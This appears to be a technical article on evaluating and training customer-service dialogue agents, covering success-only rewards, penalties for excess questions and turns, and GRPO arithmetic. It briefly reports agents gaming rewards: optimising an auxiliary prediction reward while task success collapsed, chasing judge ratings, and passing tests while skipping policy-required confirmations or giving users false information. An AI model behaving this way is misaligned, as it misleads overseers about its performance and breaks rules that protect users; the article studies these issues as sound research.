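# Scoring dialogue agents beyond task success: rewards, penalties and budgets for the questions they ask

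## How dialogue agents are scored at the end of a task

A dialogue agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person through conversation. Current agents run on a large language model, which writes their messages. They can also call tools, which are functions that search a list of flights, look up an order or issue a refund. *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a series of turns. The agent starts with incomplete information about what the user wants, and at each turn it either sends the user a message or calls a tool.

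A session is one complete conversation between an agent and a user about one task, including tool calls. A single message in a session can both give and request information. Li and colleagues split one message from an airline agent into six statements, four of which gave the user information about later flights and two of which asked which option the user preferred and whether to look at other dates. A clarifying question is a message in which the agent asks the user for information, a preference or a choice that no rule requires it to request. The last condition matters in customer service, where company policy often requires an agent to get the user's approval before changing an order, and agents should not skip those requests to ask fewer questions.

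To compare or train dialogue agents, developers score each session with a number called the reward. In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, researchers average the rewards and publish the result as the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, the training program runs many sessions and adjusts the model so that the behaviour in high-scoring sessions becomes more likely (in group-relative training, by comparing several runs of the same task). *MUA-RL* (2025) involves both uses, applying reinforcement learning to agents that talk with users and reporting results on the two benchmarks described below. The most common reward is a success-only reward, which is given at the end of a session and depends only on whether the agent completed the task.

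### Scoring one session in τ-bench

Hiring people to talk to an agent thousands of times is slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays the user. This simulated user is given private facts about the task and answers the agent's questions. *τ-bench* (short for tool-agent-user; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that most later work follows. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

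In one of the shop tasks, the simulated user is given a written instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent cannot see this instruction. It has the shop's policy document and tools for reading and changing the database, and must learn everything else from the conversation. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The session ends when the simulated user sends an end marker or the agent has used its 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

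Then a short program works out the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The term r_action is 1 if the database at the end of the task exactly matches the one correct final database, and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, the only permitted change is the return of the water bottle, refunded to her credit card. The term r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information she needed, which in this task means the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The program multiplies the two terms, so a session earns 1 only if it passes both checks. An agent that returns the bottle but omits one of the amounts gets 0, the same score as an agent that does nothing.

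Apart from those strings, nothing that happens along the way counts toward the score. The agent may look things up any number of times and ask as many questions as fit within the 30 actions. Yao and colleagues intended this, because users can word the same request in many ways, and comparing final databases lets the conversation vary without affecting the score. This method requires every task to have exactly one right outcome. To achieve that, they wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities in the transcript, rewrote the instruction and tried again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times as a check.

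They also acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be enough to make a session good. For example, an agent could issue the return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and the session would still pass because the database ends up correct.

Since both language models produce different text on each run, an agent can pass a task once and fail it another time. Yao and colleagues therefore added a measure of consistency, pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Three successes in four runs give an average of 75% but a pass^2 of 50%, because only three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes. The best agent they tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the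 shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues studied failed sessions to learn why agents fell short. Of 115 sampled shop sessions, 40 failed, four of them because the user's instruction was faulty. The agent caused the other 36, mostly by giving the user wrong information or a tool a wrong argument (55%), and otherwise by making the wrong kind of decision (25%) or finishing only part of a compound request (19%). Studying failures is a sensible way to improve a pass rate, but it leaves out sessions in which the agent succeeded after asking a string of pointless questions.

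### Users with tools of their own

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to technical support, where the user has to do things as well as answer. In its telecom tasks, the simulated user has a mock phone and 30 tools for operating it, and the agent has to talk the user through steps such as checking the status bar or turning off airplane mode. Having to work through the user cut the success rate by 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25% for its o4-mini, compared with a version in which the agent had all the tools and there was no user.

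A task in τ²-bench can draw on five kinds of check:

- the database comparison from τ-bench;
- the check for required information, also from τ-bench;
- assertions about the final state, such as that the phone has service;
- assertions in plain language about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause;
- a check that every action in the reference solution took place.

The telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state. If mobile data works at the end, the session passes.

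The plain-language assertions apply to the history of the conversation, so a designer could in principle use one to require that the agent never ask for the same fact twice. The formal setup allows this because Barres and colleagues define the reward as a function of the whole state, including the history. But none of the five criteria counts questions, and the reward indicates only success or failure.

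### Why the practice has lasted

In 2026 researchers still score agents by checking the outcome at the end of a task. Li and colleagues report the share of τ-bench sessions whose final state matches the goal. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a paper about balancing usefulness against cost in service dialogue, defines success on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench by two checks, one on the database and one on the information the agent communicates. The 2026 CAR-bench competition for agents uses Pass^3, which requires success in all three runs. Newer benchmarks still pair a simulated customer with a tool-using agent, as in *T1-Bench* (2026), which needs no person while it runs.

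Low cost is part of the appeal. Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per shop task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. A year later, Barres and colleagues paid about $0.14 per task for both together, and could run every task in all three domains once for roughly $40. Most of the labour goes into writing the tasks, but Barres and colleagues automated much of that for telecom. They combined small faults (airplane mode on, roaming off) into 2,285 tasks, used a program to confirm that each had a working solution, and kept 114.

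The results are also easy to check. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, links entries on its leaderboard to full recordings of the sessions, so anyone can read what the agent did. Scoring leaves little room for subjective judgment. As the third-party leaderboard Steel.dev points out, a program decides whether a τ-bench session passed by comparing two databases, with no language model as judge. This is very useful for training, because a model trained on another model's ratings may learn to get high ratings rather than do the task well.

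End-of-task scores can still be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's agent leaderboard, reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and points readers to a subset of the other 26. The simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample, and found user errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The remaining errors don't affect the pass rate, but they could inflate a count of the agent's questions if a muddled answer forces it to ask again.

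Agents have also become too good for some of these tests. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published results, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The top score among four models on a harder successor, TAU3-Bench, was 72.9% in June 2026, according to LLM Stats. Once nearly every session passes, the pass rate is no longer useful for comparing agents, and any remaining differences are between successful sessions.

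### Three sessions about one flight

Suppose a user wants to move a booking to another flight. Eight flights have seats, one for each combination of two dates, a morning or evening departure, and a nonstop or one-stop route. The user wants only one of them, and the agent has no reason to favour any, so each has a one in eight chance of being the right flight.

In session A, the agent asks the user for the date, then whether to fly in the morning or evening, then whether to fly nonstop or with one stop. Each answer halves the list of eight flights until one is left, and the agent books it. In session B, the agent asks the same three questions, repeats the ones about the date and time of day, and books the same flight. In session C, it asks nothing and picks one of the eight flights at random.

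| Session | Questions asked | Flights still possible at booking | Chance of the right flight | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 |

Sessions A and B leave identical databases, so both earn 1 under the τ-bench rule. The two repeated questions gave the agent no information that wasn't already in the transcript, but they did not lower its score. Session C usually earns 0, but it also earns 1 in the one case in eight where the guess is right.

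C's guess has a 1/8 chance of being right, so its pass^3, the chance of succeeding three times in a row, is 1/512. Measuring consistency therefore lowers C's score far below its average, but it does not separate B from A, because both score 1 over any number of runs. The limit of 30 actions would eventually stop B, but only after many more than two repetitions.

A success-only reward discourages an agent from asking too little, because an agent that lacks a necessary fact tends to fail. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the information that agents volunteer. When they forced agents to write out private reasoning before every action, nearly all of them told users less, and most passed fewer tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate in the shop fell from 73.0% to 66.4%. However, a success-only reward doesn't penalize an agent for asking too many questions if it eventually completes the task.

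### What a question costs the user

Whether B is worse than A depends on whether two extra questions burden the user enough to count. They may not matter much to a patient customer using a single chatbot. The case for counting them is stronger when one person looks after many agents at once. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the workforce at the company that makes the Claude models, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the study that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

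The 80% figure includes time the agent spends waiting while its user reads the last result, sits in a meeting or decides what to do next, and it does not separate this from time spent waiting for answers to questions. It comes from one company, an unusually heavy user of its own product, and Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, notes that the raw data are not public. The figure still supports the claim that the person's time was much scarcer than the agent's in these sessions. A needless question interrupts the person, who has to stop and answer it, and leaves the agent idle in the meantime.

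Employees complained about the quality of the requests as well as their number. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary on the study, cites an engineer's remark that agents raise trivial and urgent matters with the same concern, like a child who wants a juice box opened and a child with a bleeding finger. The engineer has to look to find out which it is, and by then has already been interrupted.

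Asking no questions is still not a good policy. In Session C, the agent takes up none of the user's attention while it chooses a flight, but it books the wrong one seven times out of eight.

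## Checking whether equal success scores hide unequal conversations

Sessions A and B are made up, and a real agent may rarely repeat itself as B does. A developer can check this using sessions that a benchmark has already scored. The developer keeps the successful sessions, compares only those that completed the same task, and counts how many messages and tool calls each used beyond what a person needed. People who haven't seen the counts then judge which of two sessions was more efficient. If the successful sessions are about equally short, or if people don't pick the shorter ones, the success rate is all the developer needs.

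### Choosing which sessions to compare

The comparison must include only sessions that pass the benchmark's own test, because a conversation can read well and still fail the task. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations from τ²-bench without knowing the outcomes. The raters were satisfied with 40, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed the task. The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction was no sign of success. If failed sessions stayed in the comparison, people would sometimes prefer a smooth conversation in which the agent booked the wrong flight.

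Some sessions that pass the test should also be excluded. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to search successful τ-bench sessions for violations, such as breaking company policy or giving the user false information. GPT-5 flagged about 27% of its own successful sessions and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline sessions and confirmed about 94%. Violations can directly affect the count of questions, because an agent that skips a confirmation required by policy sends one fewer message and so looks more efficient than an agent that followed the rule.

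Comparisons should stay within one task because hard tasks make sessions longer, which can make length itself look like a bad sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%, because the agents were failing on hard tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6.

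Comparing only successful runs can still mislead. If one agent solves hard tasks that another fails, its successes will be longer on average, and it will look wasteful because it solved harder tasks. *DetourBench* (2026) avoids this in an experiment that removed one sentence pointing agents to a useful view of the data. Success fell by 41 percentage points, so the remaining successes covered a different mix of problems. The experiment therefore also compared only the 176 pairs of runs in which the agent succeeded both with and without the sentence. In those pairs, removing the sentence lowered a score for how close the agent came to the shortest possible route from 0.763 to 0.637.

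Developers also need to test their agents with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated user with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, then asked them about the agent's efficiency, the number of questions it asked and the effort of answering them. τ-bench's pass/fail reward was largely unrelated to how highly people rated the interaction. Simulated users were also more cooperative than people and gave more of their information at the start. An agent may therefore need to ask real customers more questions than it asks simulated ones.

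### RideWay's reference counts and its formula

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Didi, did this kind of check for ride-hailing in *RideWay*. Their benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese, such as booking an airport pickup or planning a trip with several stops. The agent has 26 tools for actions such as looking up places, matching drivers and creating rides, and GPT-4.1 plays the user. They ran 24 models three times on each task, for a total of 4,176 sessions. A panel of three other language models judged success from a list of requirements and the final state of the booking system, and a session passed if at least two approved it. A person who rejudged 75 of the sessions agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them.

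To measure how much work each task takes, annotators took the agent's role, talking to the same simulated user and using the same tools. Their median numbers of tool calls and messages became the reference for that task. The references average 7.5 tool calls and 9.1 messages, but they range from 3 to more than 20, so a single length limit would not have suited every task. Han and colleagues call each message from the agent to the user a turn, so one turn may contain several questions or none.

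A session's excess is whatever it uses above the reference, and using less than the reference counts as zero excess. The score for a session is

U = success × λ_tool^(excess calls) × λ_turn^(excess turns)

where success is 1 or 0 and each λ is a number between 0 and 1. This is a success-gated score, which means that a failed session gets zero and waste lowers the score only when the session succeeds.

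### Fitting the penalties to human choices

Han and colleagues fitted the two λ values to human judgments. They showed annotators pairs of successful sessions on the same task and asked which session had fewer avoidable detours. The annotators saw the full transcripts but not the counts or the model names. They were asked to ignore tone and politeness, and they could call a tie. Han and colleagues used 320 votes on 44 tasks to fit the values and 80 votes on the other 14 tasks to test them.

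The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning choices between pairs into scores. Each successful session has a cost,

C = a × (excess calls) + b × (excess turns)

and the chance that an annotator prefers session i to session j depends on the difference between their costs:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(C_i − C_j))

If the costs are equal, the chance is one half, and it rises toward 1 as session j gets more expensive. A program then searches for the values of a and b that best account for the votes. It arrived at a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448, and the penalties follow from these:

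λ_tool = e^(−a) = 0.8838 and λ_turn = e^(−b) = 0.7829

Each excess tool call therefore lowers the score by about 12%, and each excess turn by about 22%. The penalty for a turn is about twice the penalty for a tool call, although the votes are consistent with a ratio anywhere from 1.4 to 3.

An agent that completes a task with no excess tool calls but three excess turns scores 0.7829 × 0.7829 × 0.7829 = 0.48. In the flight example, if session A's count were the human reference, A would score 1 and session B, with two excess turns, would score 0.61. Session C would still average 0.125 because it gets no bonus for being shorter than the reference.

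The 0.48 reflects only preferences between successful sessions. For two such sessions, the formula for P simplifies to U_i / (U_i + U_j), so an annotator should prefer a session at the reference to one with three excess turns with probability 1 / 1.48, or 68%. Annotators never compared a success with a failure, so their votes can't establish whether three extra turns are as bad as losing half a success. A developer who uses U as a training reward has to make that judgment separately.

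### How often the score agreed with people

In 75 of the 80 test votes, the annotator chose a winner. The score agreed with that choice in 78.7% of these, but the agreement rate differed greatly between kinds of session pair.

| How the two sessions differed | Pairs | Agreement with the annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 3 excess turns | 41 | 100% |
| 1 to 3 excess turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Tool calls only | 22 | 50% |
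| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

When the number of turns differed, agreement was 90.6%, but nearly all of that agreement came from large gaps. When the gap was three turns or fewer, the score was right 7 times out of 12, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The session that scored 0.48 is within three turns of a session at the reference. Han and colleagues have good evidence that people dislike long detours in conversation, but very little about one or two extra questions.

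The fitted weights also did little to improve these predictions. Adding excess calls and excess turns with equal weight agreed with the annotators on 77.3% of the 75 pairs, one pair fewer than the fitted weights. Comparing turns first and using tool calls only to break ties got one pair more. A developer who only wants to rank two sessions could skip the fitting. The weights matter more when averaging scores over many sessions, because the size of each penalty affects the result.

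When only tool calls differed, the annotators preferred the session with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times. A second annotator judged 23 such pairs and agreed with the first on 78.3%, well above the score's agreement with either of them, so the even split wasn't due to random choices. The annotators could see what the extra calls were for. In one task, the user changed the time of a booking after asking for a male, non-smoking driver. The agent dropped the preference in the session with 5 calls and applied it again to both bookings in the session with 10. In another task, the preferred session had 28 calls and the other had 20, but 18 of the 28 checked travel times between stops. Han and colleagues examined all 11 pairs in which the score and the annotator disagreed, and in every one the extra calls were mostly useful checks.

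Counting turns has the same weakness in principle, because a question that settles the destination and one that repeats an earlier question both add 1. In RideWay, the count still worked when the gap was large, perhaps because agents rarely have a good reason to take many more turns than a person. In one airport pickup, the user twice told the agent to handle the matter, but the agent still asked for the same address three times. That session had seven excess turns and one excess call, so its score under the formula is 0.16.

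There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. One annotator cast most of the votes, and all the annotators were employees or interns whose jobs include labelling data. They were reading other people's conversations, which is less annoying than answering the questions yourself. The weights may also reflect what Chinese customers expect from a ride-hailing service. The references seem to be a smaller problem. Raising or lowering all of them by one or two and repeating the fit kept agreement between 78.7% and 81.3%.

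### Efficient and inefficient successes by model

The votes drew on 496 different successful sessions. Of these, 28.8% had no excess tool calls, 34.3% had no excess turns, and only 10.3% had neither kind of excess. About two thirds of the successes therefore used more turns than the human reference.

Those shares probably overstate the waste in RideWay as a whole. Han and colleagues chose pairs that differed in calls or turns, so sessions without excess were less likely to appear. The reference is also the middle of the annotators' counts, so a person doing the task will often exceed it slightly. But the general pattern also appears outside ride-hailing. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen, found a wrong turn or a repetitive loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs.

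In RideWay, MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 24 models (87.4%) but ranked tenth on efficiency. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the success rate covers all 58 tasks and the efficiency ranking covers only the 14 test tasks. MiMo passed 78.6% of its sessions on those 14, and failed sessions score zero, so failures explain part of its lower rank. It was also inefficient mainly in its tool calls, where the score predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

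Dividing a model's average score by its success rate on the same tasks gives the average score of its successful sessions alone, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Model | Success rate, 14 test tasks | Average score, all sessions | Average score, successful sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1% | 0.705 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1% | 0.606 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.6% | 0.637 | 0.81 |
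| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 0.590 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.6% | 0.543 | 0.69 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded equally often, but Opus used noticeably more calls or turns. Fourteen tasks are too few to rank neighbouring models confidently, and the 90% intervals for these two overlap. The table also doesn't control for which tasks each model passed. Still, the differences at equal success rates are not trivial, since they are about as large as the drop from one excess tool call per session.

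### Productive and costly success with real users

RideWay's users are simulated, and its tasks have clear right answers. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) studies people working with a language model on four open-ended tasks. Three of the tasks come from an existing collection of sessions: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. For the fourth, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large dataset and chart the result.

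A language model graded each final product from 1 to 5, and its grades correlated with those of human graders at 0.68 on the first three tasks and 0.74 on the fourth. Imai and colleagues measured the cost of a session in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They counted every token the user wrote and half of every token the agent wrote, since reading is faster than writing. A session's productivity is

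P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is quality, C is cost, and z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session one standard deviation above average in both quality and cost therefore gets zero. They call a good result at low cost a productive success, and a good result at high cost a costly success.

Among the trip plans with the top grade, the lowest token count was 854 and the highest was 60,324, about 70 times as many. Those are the two extremes, and a user who enjoys planning a holiday may have chosen to keep talking. But in the other tasks too, token counts for sessions with the same grade often differed by a factor of ten or more. Much of the token count is text for the user to read, so it doesn't measure how many questions the agents asked.

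Whether longer conversations went with better results depended on the task:

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
| --- | --- |
| Writing about related work | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing a table | −0.13 |
| Testing a hypothesis and drawing a chart | −0.48 |

This is a problem for anyone who wants to penalize every turn equally. In the writing task, a flat penalty per turn would take the most points from the sessions that produced the best work. The correlations don't establish that the extra conversation improved the writing, because people who cared more about the result may have stayed longer. But they are a good reason to set the reference separately for each kind of task, as RideWay does.

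Asking users for a rating at the end of a session may not replace this counting. Imai and colleagues tested whether users gave lower ratings to costlier sessions when quality was the same. Of six ratings, only overall satisfaction clearly fell as cost rose (a correlation of −0.24). Ratings of the outcome, communication, speed and effectiveness showed no clear relationship with cost. Confidence in the result rose with cost (+0.41), perhaps because people trust work they have put effort into. Some of the samples had only about 40 sessions each, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The results probably differ from RideWay's because RideWay's annotators looked specifically for detours with two transcripts side by side, while a user who rates one session has nothing to compare it with.

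Imai and colleagues also looked at who asked the questions in the most and least productive quarters of sessions, 59 in each. They used GPT-5.1 to label messages that probed, meaning they asked something to clarify or redirect the work. The agent probed in 44% of its turns in productive sessions and 27% in unproductive ones. In the first 30% of the session, the figures were 48% and 31%. Users corrected misunderstandings more often in unproductive sessions, an average of 0.83 times per session compared with 0.22 in productive ones.

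Agents probed 1.81 times per session in both groups, so a developer who saw only the total number of questions would have found no difference between them. Productive sessions had about half as many turns, so probes made up a larger share of them. They were shorter partly because Imai and colleagues count low cost as part of productivity. It may be right that agents should ask early, before a wrong assumption has spread through the work, but these numbers don't prove it.

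### Evidence that successful agents already ask well

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which changes tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Spotify, so that an agent has to consult the user. In one task, the user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but there are two such notes. In others, the request is impossible as stated, or the user has asked to confirm a purchase under certain conditions. Each of the 516 tasks comes with a list of the questions the agent needs to ask and the user's answers. If the agent asks anything else, the simulated user declines to help and may tell it to decide for itself.

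Because the list is known in advance, Chen and colleagues could measure question recall, the share of needed facts that the agent obtained by asking, and question precision, the share of its questions that were needed. For agents that write code to operate the apps, the difference between successes and failures was large:

| Outcome | Question recall | Question precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful sessions | 100% | 80–91% |
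| Failed sessions | 37–40% | 40–47% |

On this evidence, successful agents ask for everything they need and little else. Rewarding success would then mostly reward good questions, and a separate penalty on questions might not be worth adding.

The recall is perfect largely because of how the tasks work. Chen and colleagues deliberately removed the facts and checked that a solution needs them. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5.5 fell from 41.8% to 12.8%. When the agent had all the answers from the start, its success rate rose to 78.1%. An agent that hasn't asked will usually fail, so the successful sessions are bound to be ones in which it asked.

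High precision is more informative, since nothing in the tasks stops an agent from asking ten useless questions and then succeeding. But this compares successes and failures across different tasks, and the same kind of comparison led to the wrong conclusion about coding agents. A confusing task could cause both bad questions and failure. Even in successful sessions, between 9% and 20% of the questions were not on the list. Some of those may have been reasonable. Chen and colleagues left precision out of the main score because they thought it would be impractical to list every sensible question in advance.

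Models can also rank differently on success and precision. Among the six code-writing agents, the one built on Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (48.6%) and the highest recall (69.4%), but the lowest precision (59.9% over all its sessions). The agent built on Kimi K2.6 had the highest precision (68.8%) but a lower success rate. A developer who chose among these agents by success alone would pick the one with the largest share of questions off the list. That might well be the right choice, but the success rate doesn't show that it comes with lower precision.

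RideWay also contains some contrary evidence. Across all 24 models, success over the 58 tasks and efficiency on the 14 test tasks have a rank correlation of 0.785, where 1 means both measures rank the models identically. When both measures cover the same 14 tasks, the ordinary correlation is 0.959. The agreement is partly arithmetic, because every failure scores zero and a model that mostly fails can't have a high average. Among the 12 models with the highest efficiency scores, the rank correlation is −0.161, with a 90% interval from −0.664 to 0.420. With so few models, there could be a moderate relationship in either direction.

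### When the success rate is good enough

Success rate is a good proxy for overall score when agents differ widely in ability. On RideWay's test tasks, success rates ran from 2.4% to 92.9%, while the average score of successful sessions ranged only from 0.58 to 0.85 among the 14 top-ranked models. An agent that succeeds twice as often as another will nearly always score higher overall, however many extra questions it asks. Early in development, when an agent still fails half its tasks, fixing the failures is likely to help users more than shortening the conversations.

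Task success is a less reliable guide to users' ratings when comparing strong agents. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared people's ratings of software agents with benchmark results for different types of task. Between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, the types of task with larger benchmark gains also tended to have larger rating gains, with a correlation of 0.66. Between Claude 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.18. A benchmark that matches users' ratings for one pair of models may therefore not match them for the next.

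How much the extra messages bother the user also matters, and the number of questions alone doesn't show this. If successful sessions exceed the human reference by only a turn or two, RideWay's results give little reason to think people will notice, and a developer can reasonably keep using the success rate. If they often differ by more than three turns, people are likely to prefer the shorter ones, at least for routine services such as booking a ride. For tasks like writing, where longer sessions may be better, someone has to read the transcripts. This doesn't have to be a large project, since RideWay's own test used 80 votes on 14 tasks.

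## What an agent learns when every success earns the same reward

A success-only reward can train an agent badly when the agent is either very good or very poor at its task. An agent that nearly always succeeds has a problem of ties: it earns as much for a wasteful session as for an efficient one, so training doesn't reduce the waste. An agent that nearly always fails usually earns nothing, whatever it asks, so it may never learn that asking helps. This second problem is called sparse reward. The two problems need different remedies, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the other.

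### How group-relative training uses a reward

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the best-known form of group-relative training, each run in a group of runs of the same task gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. Training makes everything the agent wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

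All the agent's messages in a run usually share one advantage, so a pointless question in a successful run becomes more likely along with the useful ones. If pointless questions are equally common in successful and failed runs, the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel over many groups, and the agent keeps asking them about as often as before. But if an extra question has even a small chance of preventing a failure, a success-only reward favours asking it, because asking carries no penalty.

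In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how much an agent learns from a group of runs when each reward is either 1 or 0. If k of G runs succeed, the strength of the update is √(k(G − k))/G, which is also the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight runs, that is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for seven, and 0 for eight or none. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G runs earn the same reward, and the agent learns nothing from them, is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

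| Chance of success per run | Groups of eight that teach nothing | Usual reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 85% | every run failed |
| 50% | 1% | either |
| 90% | 43% | every run succeeded |
| 98% | 85% | every run succeeded |

Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that all attempts earn the same reward in 44% of groups. The formula depends only on success rates, so it also applies to conversations. If an agent averages 99%, as the leading ones do on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, it would learn nothing from at least 92% of groups of eight under a success-only reward, however differently the conversations went.

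### Why the size of the charge disappears

Suppose an agent attempts the flight booking four times and succeeds every time, with 3, 3, 5 and 5 questions. Under a success-only reward, every run earns 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each question. Suppose four successful dialogues contain 3, 3, 5 and 5 questions, and each earns a reward of 1 before the penalty. A penalty of 0.05 per question makes the rewards 0.85, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75. Their average is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 0.001 makes the rewards 0.997, 0.997, 0.995 and 0.995. The standard deviation falls to 0.001, but the advantages are the same.

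The charge cancels for any group in which every run succeeds. If c is the charge and q is the number of questions in a run, the reward is 1 − cq. Its distance from the average is −c(q − average q), and the standard deviation is c times the standard deviation of q. Dividing one by the other removes c:

advantage = −(q − average q) / standard deviation of q

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same result for a penalty on the length of a model's reasoning, provided the penalty outweighs the tiny constant in the divisor. With a typical constant of 0.000001, the charge in this example would have to fall to about a millionth before the advantages halved.

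The normalization also exaggerates small differences. If four successful runs ask 3, 3, 3 and 4 questions, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three shorter runs and −1.73 for the longer one. In a group with three successes, one failure and no penalty for questions, the failed run also gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages one extra question in the first group as strongly as a failure in the second. People in the RideWay comparison barely noticed differences of one to three turns, so the effect of the extra question is far out of proportion to what users care about.

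A failed run changes the picture. Suppose the fourth run still asks five questions but books the wrong flight:

| Run | Advantage, no charge | Charge of 0.001 | Charge of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 questions, success | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.65 |
| 3 questions, success | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.65 |
| 5 questions, success | +0.58 | +0.57 | +0.43 |
| 5 questions, failure | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

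Most of the spread in rewards now comes from the failed run, so the size of the penalty for asking questions matters again. The five-question success still has a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the shorter successes have. When all four runs succeeded, its advantage was −1.

The same arithmetic gives the number of questions above the group's average that a successful run can ask before its advantage turns negative. If the penalty applies to every run, this limit is the share of failed runs in the group divided by the penalty per question. With a penalty of 0.05, the limit is five questions when one run in four fails, 1.25 when one in sixteen fails, and zero when none fail. A fixed penalty therefore becomes stricter as the agent improves. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this problem for long answers, using a group in which 15 of 16 are correct.

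A large penalty can cause training to discourage correct answers when failures are common. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty lowers their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that penalizing only successful runs for length also creates a distortion, because failed runs then count as zero length in the group's average. In the table's group, the three successes average 3.67 questions, but the program in effect compares them with 2.75, so even the shortest successes look slightly too long. Comparing successful runs only with each other would avoid this.

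### Does the cancellation matter in real training?

The clearest experiment concerns groups in which every run fails. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. When a whole group failed, the predictions made up much of the difference between runs, and normalization scaled that difference up to what it would be in a group with both successes and failures. Agents ended up predicting almost perfectly, but their final success rate was 1% or lower with each of the three sizes of extra reward Wang tried, the largest ten times the smallest. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

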